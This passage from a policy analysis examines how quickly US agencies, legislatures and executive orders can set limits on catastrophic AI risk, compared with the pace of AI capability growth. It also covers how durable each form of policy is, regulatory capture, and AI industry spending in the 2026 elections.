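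| Answer the comments and finish the rule, with a second White House review | About 18 months, by transport officials' estimate |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | Usually at least 60 days for a major rule |
| Litigation | More than two years for the EPA's methylene chloride rule |

White House review of a rule can run past its deadline. Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says* reports that review typically takes 60 days, but 120 or more in some cases. A rule normally stays in force during litigation unless a court suspends it, so a lawsuit doesn't always cause delay. But if the agency loses, it may have to start again, as OSHA did with benzene.

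### How long rules take in practice

The 16 rules that GAO examined took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14, though GAO warned that they were not representative. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covered all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010, which took an average of seven years and nine months, including more than three years between proposal and final rule. OSHA began work on a silica dust standard in 1997 and finished it in 2016.

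Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports Public Citizen's finding that economically significant rules took about two and a half years on average, and almost four years at the EPA. The average rose above four years when an agency first published an advance notice asking for ideas, perhaps because agencies do this for their hardest rules.

In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that required analyses, White House review and lawsuits had "ossified" rulemaking, and that agencies were turning to other ways of setting policy, as Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* recounts. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim on rules from every active federal rule-writing agency between 1983 and 2006. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they concluded that agencies could issue many rules fairly quickly, and that procedural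 requirements might even speed them up, though this effect could reverse as a proposal aged. Their *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) extended the inquiry back to 1950 and again found little sign of a widespread problem.

In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) replied that their data did not refute the ossification thesis. His strongest evidence is that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets.

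Much of the disagreement over how long rulemaking takes comes from averaging very different rules together. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* found a median of 13 months, but its sample included many rules from the agency that runs Medicare, which updates its payment rates every year. The four OSHA rules in the same sample averaged a decade from proposal to completion. A limit on AI risk would be new, expensive and disputed, so two and a half to four years seems more realistic than 13 months. Studies of finished rules also leave out rules that agencies never attempted because the process looked too hard.

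White House review may slow rulemaking less than its critics suppose. Towns (2009), a House committee chairman, pointed out in a letter that the Securities and Exchange Commission, then exempt from review, averaged about one year per rule in GAO's sample, against five and a half for the EPA and seven for the FDA. But these agencies regulate different things, so the gap may have other causes. A 1992 study of 150 EPA rules, described on the law review site Jotwell, found barely any link between review and the time a rule took. An independent AI commission would be subject to review too, because President Trump extended it to independent agencies in 2025.

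### How far capability moves while a rule is pending

If capability doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *T* months, capability grows by this factor before the rule takes effect:

growth = 2^(T/d)

If the doubling time *d* is four months, a four-year rule spans 12 doublings, or about 4,000-fold growth, while a six-month rule spans 1.5 doublings, or about 2.8-fold growth.

The best-known estimates of *d* come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, judged by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. At these two rates, time horizons would grow 2.6-fold and 4.1-fold in six months, and about 2,300-fold and almost 90,000-fold in four years.

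Small errors in *d* therefore matter a lot for a slow rule. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take on METR's tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But shortening a four-month doubling time by 10% raises the four-year figure from about 4,000-fold to about 10,000-fold, and lengthening it by 10% lowers the figure to about 1,900-fold.

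The pace may also be increasing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR based this estimate on a different index, but if the doubling time of the time horizon fell from four months to two, the time horizon would grow eightfold even during a six-month rulemaking.

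#### What the time horizon leaves out

These figures do not mean that a model becomes thousands of times more dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can check the answers. The measure is therefore more informative about hacking than about the laboratory work needed to make a virus. It also does not cover how well a developer's safeguards work or how many people want to misuse the model, both of which affect the probability of a catastrophe.

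A tenfold increase in task length does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Long extrapolations are even less reliable. Growth of 4,000-fold would take a model from five-hour tasks to tasks that occupy an expert for about ten working years, but in January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

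*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on the original kind of task but did worse where success depended on judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

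*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's trend with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at about that size, or five doublings, horizons for real work would trail the trend by about 20 months but grow just as fast. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the doubling time, *d*, longer for real work than for METR's tests.

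Risk can also rise in steps. A model's time horizon might grow tenfold without the model becoming able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and a slight further improvement might then give it that ability. The growth formula is better for showing how quickly a technical trigger becomes outdated than for predicting harm.

### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

The federal government has tried to write a rule for frontier models. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require developers to report on their most powerful models. The department used the Defense Production Act to send companies a mandatory survey within three months, but it took more than ten months to propose a permanent reporting rule, which appeared in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024.

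The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have required companies to report on their work but set no limits on risk. Each quarter, they would have told the department about any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned to carry out within six months, and about any very large computing cluster. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions on topics such as cybersecurity and safety test results. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering its questions would take them a total of about 5,000 hours a year. It also expected to update the thresholds as technology advanced. The commerce secretary said the rule would help the government "keep pace with new developments in AI technology", according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*.

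The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order 101 days later, on 20 January 2025, and the department never issued a final rule. Less than 15 months had passed since the order, so the department was not slow by the usual standards. But even a light rule for a handful of companies was still unfinished when an election brought in a new administration. The survey succeeded because the department used an existing power to question companies directly.

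### Legislatures on the same clock

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its duties for general-purpose models first applied in August 2025, 51 months later, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Legislators added those duties during the negotiations, as such models became widely used. A US agency that made such a large change to a proposed rule would normally have to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

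California moved much faster. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The governor had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024. The process took about 23 months if counted from that first attempt.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework for licensing advanced AI models in September 2023. More than three years later, Congress had passed no binding law on catastrophic AI risk.

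| Measure | Months | Growth if capability doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, introduction to effect | 12 | 8-fold |
| Economically significant US rule, average | 30 | About 180-fold |
| GAO's 16 rules, average | 48 | About 4,000-fold |
| EU AI Act, proposal to first duties for general-purpose models | 51 | About 7,000-fold |
| GAO's 58 OSHA standards, average | 93 | About 10 million-fold |

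The last figure mainly shows why extrapolating so far is unreliable. The comparison also makes legislatures look faster than they are, since it leaves out bills that never pass. If a statute delegates the important decisions, the public has to wait for the statute and then for the rule.

Congress can shorten the second wait with deadlines, and the FRONTIER Act would give agencies 180 days for some tasks. Statutes or courts set deadlines for nine of OSHA's 58 standards, and those nine took 55 months on average, about half as long as the others. Congress had also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures, so the deadlines don't explain all of the difference. EPA officials told GAO that the Clean Air Act's requirement to review certain standards regularly had helped them, but OSHA has no such requirement.

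### Faster tools and their legal price

An agency may skip advance notice and comment if it has "good cause", meaning that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It can then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. Courts read this exception narrowly and may reject a claim of good cause if the agency created the emergency by waiting.

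In January 2022 the Supreme Court accepted that the health department had good cause to skip advance public comment on a rule requiring vaccination at health facilities that take federal money. The department had wanted the rule in place before an expected winter surge of infections. An AI agency could make a similar argument if testers found that a new model could disable power grids. Its case would be weaker if it cited only the general speed of AI progress, which has been widely known for years.

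Congress can authorise interim rules in advance. GAO examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without first proposing them. For 84 of these, the agencies cited a statute that allowed or required them to skip the proposal, dictated the rule's content, or set a deadline too short for a proposal. GAO also found that agencies did not always respond to comments they received after issuing the rules, and an agency that doesn't respond weakens its claim to be accountable.

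Guidance is quicker still, because an agency can explain within weeks how it interprets the law or what evidence it expects, without taking public comments. But guidance does not bind companies, and courts have struck down guidance that officials enforced as though it were binding. If an AI agency announced in guidance that models failing a certain test were too dangerous, it would still have to prove that any particular model was unlawful.

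Adopting an existing technical standard saves an agency from writing its own. In 1970 Congress told OSHA to adopt industry standards within two years and let it do so without taking public comments. OSHA gained hundreds of requirements this way, but by 2012 it had never updated the vast majority of them, despite decades of new technology. A rule could instead adopt each new edition of a standard automatically, but that would let a private body change the law, which raises the constitutional problem of private delegation. AI developers also have few mature standards on catastrophic risk for an agency to adopt.

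Emergency powers do not always let agencies act quickly. OSHA may issue a temporary standard without the usual procedure when workers face a "grave danger", but it has to replace the standard within six months. A court threw out its 1983 emergency limit on asbestos, and OSHA did not issue another emergency standard until 2021. The FAA, by contrast, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the plane's second crash, in 2019. The FAA had clear authority over the plane, which it had already certified, and it had to judge the facts about one aircraft rather than write a rule for an industry.

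### Whether a risk tolerance ages more slowly

A risk limit stated as the probability of a given harm should outlast a technical trigger because it does not mention the technology. Many experts considered the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations outdated within about two years. The EPA's benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 lifetime cancer risk dates from 1989, and the agency was still using it in the 2020s. A limit of 1 in 100,000 on the yearly chance of more than 1,000 deaths would cover an unforeseen danger from a new training method, whereas a list of required tests covers only the dangers anticipated when it was written.

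The obvious objection is that the tests used to enforce such a limit go out of date as fast as any other technical rule. The hypothetical agency would have to revise its requirement that safeguards block 99% of attempts whenever attackers became more numerous or more skilled. If each revision took four years, the limit, however durable, would protect few people.

Whether rulemaking can keep pace depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the agency must prove that a model is too dangerous, a dangerous model stays legal until the agency's tests can detect the danger. If developers must prove that their models are within the risk limit, the limit applies to new dangers immediately, and the agency can issue guidance on what evidence it would accept. The agency would then need slow rulemaking mainly to set the limit and the rules on proof, and it could deal with particular models through individual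 orders. It might still abuse its power by demanding evidence that nobody could supply, so developers would need a quick way to challenge its decisions.

Limits on acceptable risk also become outdated. People might accept more risk than they do now if they came to depend on AI for medical treatment, or less if a near miss frightened them. A limit on the risk from each model also allows more total risk as the number of models grows. If the limit instead covers all models together, the agency has to divide the same total among more and more companies.

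## How long executive orders, agency rules and statutes last

In the United States, a president can end a risk limit in an executive order by signing a new order. Ending a limit in an agency rule usually takes years of work, and ending one in a statute takes another statute.

### What it takes to undo each one

Notice & Comment explains that a president can revoke an earlier executive order by issuing a new one. The president does not have to take public comments or produce evidence. If an order had capped the yearly chance of an AI disaster at 1 in 100,000, a new president could cancel the cap on inauguration day.

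An agency must give a reasoned analysis when it withdraws a rule, just as it must when it adopts one. The leading Supreme Court case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department required carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. In 1981, under President Reagan, its traffic safety agency dropped the requirement before it took effect. The agency reasoned that carmakers would mostly choose belts that owners could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Court found this analysis inadequate because the agency had never considered requiring airbags in every car and had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly. In 1984 the department adopted a new version of the requirement.

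*State Farm* protects the factual parts of a rule better than the value judgment in it. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one. The agency must explain the change more fully mainly when it contradicts its own earlier findings or when people have relied on the old policy. An AI agency that wanted to declare a model harmless after finding it dangerous would have to explain why it was disregarding its earlier test results. But an agency that wanted to raise the tolerated risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 could accept every earlier finding and argue that it now gave more weight to AI's benefits. It would still have to take comments and answer them, but a court would have fewer grounds to reject the change.

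Congress can cancel a recent rule much faster. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, simple majorities in both houses can do so if the president signs the resolution, and senators cannot filibuster it. Afterwards, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later law allows it. In 2001 Congress used the Act to cancel OSHA's rule on injuries from heavy lifting and repetitive movement. The rule had taken about ten years to write, and OSHA has never replaced it. In 2017 and 2018 Congress cancelled 16 rules this way.

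The Congressional Review Act matters most after a new president takes office, because presidents rarely sign resolutions cancelling their own agencies' rules. A new Congress can review rules that agencies finished in roughly the last 60 working days of the previous session. If an agency began a rule on a president's first day and took four years, the average in GAO's sample, it would finish late enough that the next Congress and president could cancel the rule.

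To repeal a statute, opponents need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A party that wins the presidency and narrow majorities in both houses can revoke executive orders and cancel recent agency rules, but may be unable to repeal a statute on AI risk.

### Evidence on survival

Executive orders last longer than many people assume. Presidents issued nearly 6,500 of them between 1937 and January 2021, and later orders have revoked only about a quarter. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, analysed revocations up to 2013 and found that an order's survival depends on its own features and on the later political climate. A non-ceremonial order has, on average, about an 11% chance of being revoked in the following presidential term. That chance rises by about 4.5 percentage points if the next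 president comes from the other party.

Many executive orders survive because nobody has a reason to revoke them. Revoking an order also often changes little. In 1986, for example, a single Reagan order revoked more than 360 others that the White House called obsolete or inactive. An order on a subject as contested as AI is more likely to be revoked than the average suggests.

How long an order lasts also depends on what it does. Presidents have revoked 21% of the orders that moved, disposed of or set aside government property or staff, compared with 30% of the others. In 2015 President Obama recalled some military equipment from local police forces, including tracked armoured vehicles. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the National Guard in Michigan had destroyed that state's vehicles in target practice. A risk tolerance has no such lasting effect, because it works only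 while officials apply it. *Persistent unilateral action*, a theoretical paper, describes how an order can also last by changing the power of interest groups. If an order required outside audits of AI models, for example, the auditing firms might lobby to keep it.

Research on statutes usually measures how soon Congress amends or repeals them. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones. According to a report on their later work, listed in the grants database Grantome, Congress also amends laws sooner if it passed them under divided government. An AI bill would probably need votes from both parties to pass the Senate, so it may be less durable by this measure. But an amendment may strengthen a law or bring it up to date, so early amendment is not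 always a failure.

Outright repeal is most likely when a unified party returns to power after a long time in the minority, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), which covers major repeals from 1877 to 2012. When Republicans took both houses in 1995, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal, according to the paper's statistical model. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that changes in the partisan makeup of Congress strongly affected whether a programme survived and how much money it received.

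Agencies do not always last either. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports David Lewis's finding that 251 of the 426 agencies established since 1946, or 59%, no longer existed by 1997.

These studies do not compare orders, rules and statutes by the same measure, and a policy may last because most people want it. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff addressed the second problem by studying more than 800 close referendums in US states since 1900. Measures that barely passed should have had about as much support as measures that barely failed. *How long do policy changes matter* reports that just under 80% of those that barely passed were in force 100 years later, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. The most likely reason is that people stop paying attention after the vote. Policies were less durable when public interest in them was likely to grow, as it probably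 is for AI. In his smaller sample from Congress, defeated proposals often passed later in a weaker form.

Before companies spend money on complying with a rule, they have to guess how long it will last. Suppose safeguards would cost a developer $400 million, and the fine for lacking them in three years would be $600 million. The developer would build them if it were sure the rule would survive. But if it gave the rule an even chance, the expected fine would be $300 million, so it would expect to save money by waiting. A rule that companies doubt will last can therefore fail to protect anyone even before a president revokes it.

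### Federal AI policy from 2023 to 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Developers still decided how much risk to accept. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, under which refusing to answer questions can be a crime. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but this did not change the Act, so a later president could try to restore the reports.

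In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, to protect companies from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". He told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. But a president cannot repeal a state statute by order, and California's SB 53 took effect about three weeks later. If a court struck down a state law before Congress passed a federal one, developers could set their own risk tolerance in that state.

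Trump's own policy then shifted. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) contrasts his early instruction to end Biden's measures on advanced AI with two more cautious directives of June 2026. One was Executive Order 14409. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), officials cancelled a signing in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks objected overnight. The version Trump signed on 2 June reduced the maximum time the government had to examine a model from 90 days in the May draft to 30.

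*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order published in the Federal Register, instructs officials to build a classified process for measuring AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. By its own terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

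The NSA director sets the threshold for which AI models the order covers. If testers found that a covered model could disable a power grid, the order would not give them the authority to stop its release. The order would not cover a model that could help a novice make a virus unless the model was also good at hacking. Because the process is classified, outsiders might not learn if the director raised the threshold.

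The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies could decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find some risks. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The administration thereby directly decided that one model's risk was too high, a power Order 14409 does not give officials. If a company complies with such a demand instead of suing, no court decides whether it was lawful.

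On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The accord asks each company for internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

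The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and the accord does not set a common level of acceptable risk for them to apply. An auditor could therefore find that a company's controls worked as intended without determining whether the remaining risk was tolerable.

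| Measure | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | What a court could enforce | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | Developers | Duties to report, under the Defense Production Act | A new order, which ended it in 2025 |
| December 2025 order | Developers, wherever a challenge to a state law succeeds | Only limits on states that already exist in federal law | A new order |
| Order 14409 | Developers | Nothing against a developer that stays out | A new order |
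| White House accord | Developers | Nothing directly | A company's decision to stop complying |

A company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might be sued for misleading customers or investors. Any penalty would be for breaking the promise, regardless of how dangerous the model was. The companies might keep their promises anyway to protect their reputations, though Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

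### The drawbacks of a law that lasts

The mistakes in a durable law also last. The Delaney Clause still forces the FDA to ban colourings that the agency does not consider dangerous to people. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (Merrill, 2018) argues that political polarisation has made many basic statutes extremely hard to amend, including the Administrative Procedure Act and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Legislators can sometimes revise an AI law in months, as the EU did with its Digital Omnibus. But if Congress set a limit on AI risk that proved too loose, the companies that benefited from it would need only 41 senators to block a stricter one.

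Executive orders are much faster. Trump approved the final version of Order 14409 on a Monday night, aides finished the wording the next morning, and he signed it that day, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. According to the blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), officials had completed the voluntary testing framework and reviewed it with four companies by 4 August. But they could move this quickly partly because the framework obliged no company to do anything. An order that tried to impose a binding risk limit would need a statute behind it, and developers would probably challenge it in court.

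A statute can also remain law but have no effect if Congress stops funding it. In 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science, but never repealed the 1972 law that created the office. Order 14409 is similarly vulnerable because it depends on money that Congress has already provided. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the order required it to set up.

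Officials can also decline to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce, unless the statute limits the agency's discretion. An administration that disliked a statutory limit on AI risk could therefore stop testing models against it. The limit would remain law, so a later administration could start enforcing it again without a new vote in Congress. When a statute requires a specific step, such as issuing a rule by a certain date, courts can order the agency to take it.

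## Which institution industry can capture more easily

Officials who decline to enforce a risk limit may be carrying out their president's policy, but they may also be serving the industry they oversee. Capture, in which a public body is steered towards the interests of that industry and away from the public interest, can happen in a legislature as well as in an agency.

### How to recognise capture

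A lenient rule can be a good one, so a rule that pleases companies is not proof of capture. Under the stricter test that Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines capture much more broadly, as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, ordinary lobbying counts as capture, including lobbying by charities.

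With AI, the first step of Carpenter and Moss's test is the hardest, because people disagree about how much risk the public interest allows. A stated tolerance would help. In the invented country, safeguards must block 99% of misuse attempts to keep one model's share of the risk at 1 in a million. If developers persuaded the agency to accept 90%, the risk would rise to 1 in 100,000, and any outsider could show that it was ten times the allotted share. If the law required only "reasonable" safeguards, the agency could call 90% reasonable, and without a stated limit nobody could prove that policy had shifted.

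George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic statement of capture theory, argues that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to each company, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to compete with railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, for which trucks were a poor substitute. Stigler described industries offering votes and money to elected politicians in exchange for regulation, although people often cite him against agencies.

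Experts on AI policy mostly fear that companies will prevent regulation rather than acquire it. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned companies' influence over the policy agenda, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academic research and nine control of information. Interviews with so few people show where experts expect trouble but don't measure how much influence companies have.

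### How companies influence agencies

An agency regulating AI would depend on developers for much of its information. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. A developer could answer every question truthfully and still influence a rule by choosing which tests to run.

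Companies can also influence a rule through public comments. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee compared more than 30 federal rules with almost 1,700 comments submitted between 1994 and 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they supplied a larger share of the comments. But most of these rules attracted little attention, and a limit on the risk of AI catastrophe would attract far more.

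The best evidence on AI is less alarming. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses sent 709 of them, more than any other group, even without counting trade associations. But comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. The paper found little sign that companies were capturing agencies through comments alone.

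Citation counts don't show whose arguments an agency accepted, and they miss private meetings. The companies may also have relied on trade associations, which usually represent companies. Tran and colleagues found that these associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. They also describe Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discussed comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps to prepare for a lawsuit.

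Officials who hope to work for the industry later may go easy on it, a problem known as the revolving door. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) tested this on 336 enforcement lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The prospect of a private job seemed, on the whole, to make the lawyers more aggressive, probably because they could show their skill through tough cases. Lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

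A poorly funded agency relies on the industry's own experts. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes of that plane killed 346 people. Congress was partly responsible for this delegation. In October 2018, weeks before the first crash, it passed a law after industry lobbying that made it harder for the FAA to take such work back. The law came too late to affect the plane's approval, but it is an example of companies weakening an agency through the legislature.

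### How companies influence legislatures

Campaign money buys access to legislators. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The researchers randomly chose which offices would learn that the visitors were donors and which would hear only that the visitors were constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when they knew donors were coming. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

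Lobbyists also do work that legislators lack the staff to do. In 2013 the New York Times reported that more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to loosen a rule on derivatives trading reflected Citigroup's recommendations. Congress passed a version the next year as part of a large spending bill. Legislatures have a revolving door too. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when the senator left office, which suggests that clients were paying for the connection as well as the lobbyist's knowledge.

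Companies can also block a bill more easily than they can get one passed, because a bill needs several people's support. Suppose it needs five: a committee chair in each house, the leader of each house and the president. If the industry has an independent 10% chance of winning over each one, it has about a 41% chance of stopping the bill, because one refusal is enough. But if it wants a bill that all five would otherwise reject, it must win over all of them, and its chance is only 1 in 100,000. If an agency head can issue, weaken or withhold a rule alone, the industry's chance is 10% whichever outcome it wants. Real politicians influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

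### What happened to two state bills

California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The legislature wrote that standard itself, but from 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute threshold for coverage, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have included members from the AI industry and the open-source community, alongside experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The industry would therefore have helped decide which models the law covered.

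OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Legislators amended it in August 2024, partly to meet requests from Anthropic, which then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The amendments dropped a planned state office for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Both houses passed the amended bill by wide margins, but eight California Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did so in September. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost and ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

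The veto partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the companies wanted the bill to fail and worked to defeat it. But Newsom had a defensible reason of his own, since compute is an imperfect measure of danger, as many supporters of regulation agree. A year later he signed SB 53, which companies found easier to accept and which does not ban unreasonably risky models.

New York followed a similar course. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the part of the bill that came closest to a public standard of acceptable risk. Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who agreed in December to sign the bill only with amendments based largely on SB 53. The amended law dropped the ban and mainly requires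 developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

In both states, large majorities of legislators supported the stricter bill despite the lobbying, but the companies got more of what they wanted from the governor, who alone could veto it. The outcomes reflect how many people can stop a bill more than how willing legislators are to resist companies.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

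AI developers began spending seriously on federal lobbying only recently. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. By 2025 each was spending about $3 million. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $24 million in 2024.

Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include investors Marc Andreessen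 and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and Public First about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count, for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
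| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |

*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the figures for the last three races. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, and his defeat was Leading the Future's most prominent success. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network defeated one supporter of regulation without electing an opponent of it.

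These results are weak evidence about the power of money. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), who favour regulation, report in *AISN #85* that the super PAC Tomorrow Together won all six races in which it spent money, but they call AI's effect on congressional results unclear.

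Spending can influence legislators even when it does not decide elections, and election results would not reveal that influence. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. White thinks super PACs back likely winners to buy or reward loyalty, and a grateful committee chair might be worth more to a company than one extra vote in the House. A member might also avoid writing a bill like the RAISE Act for fear of millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

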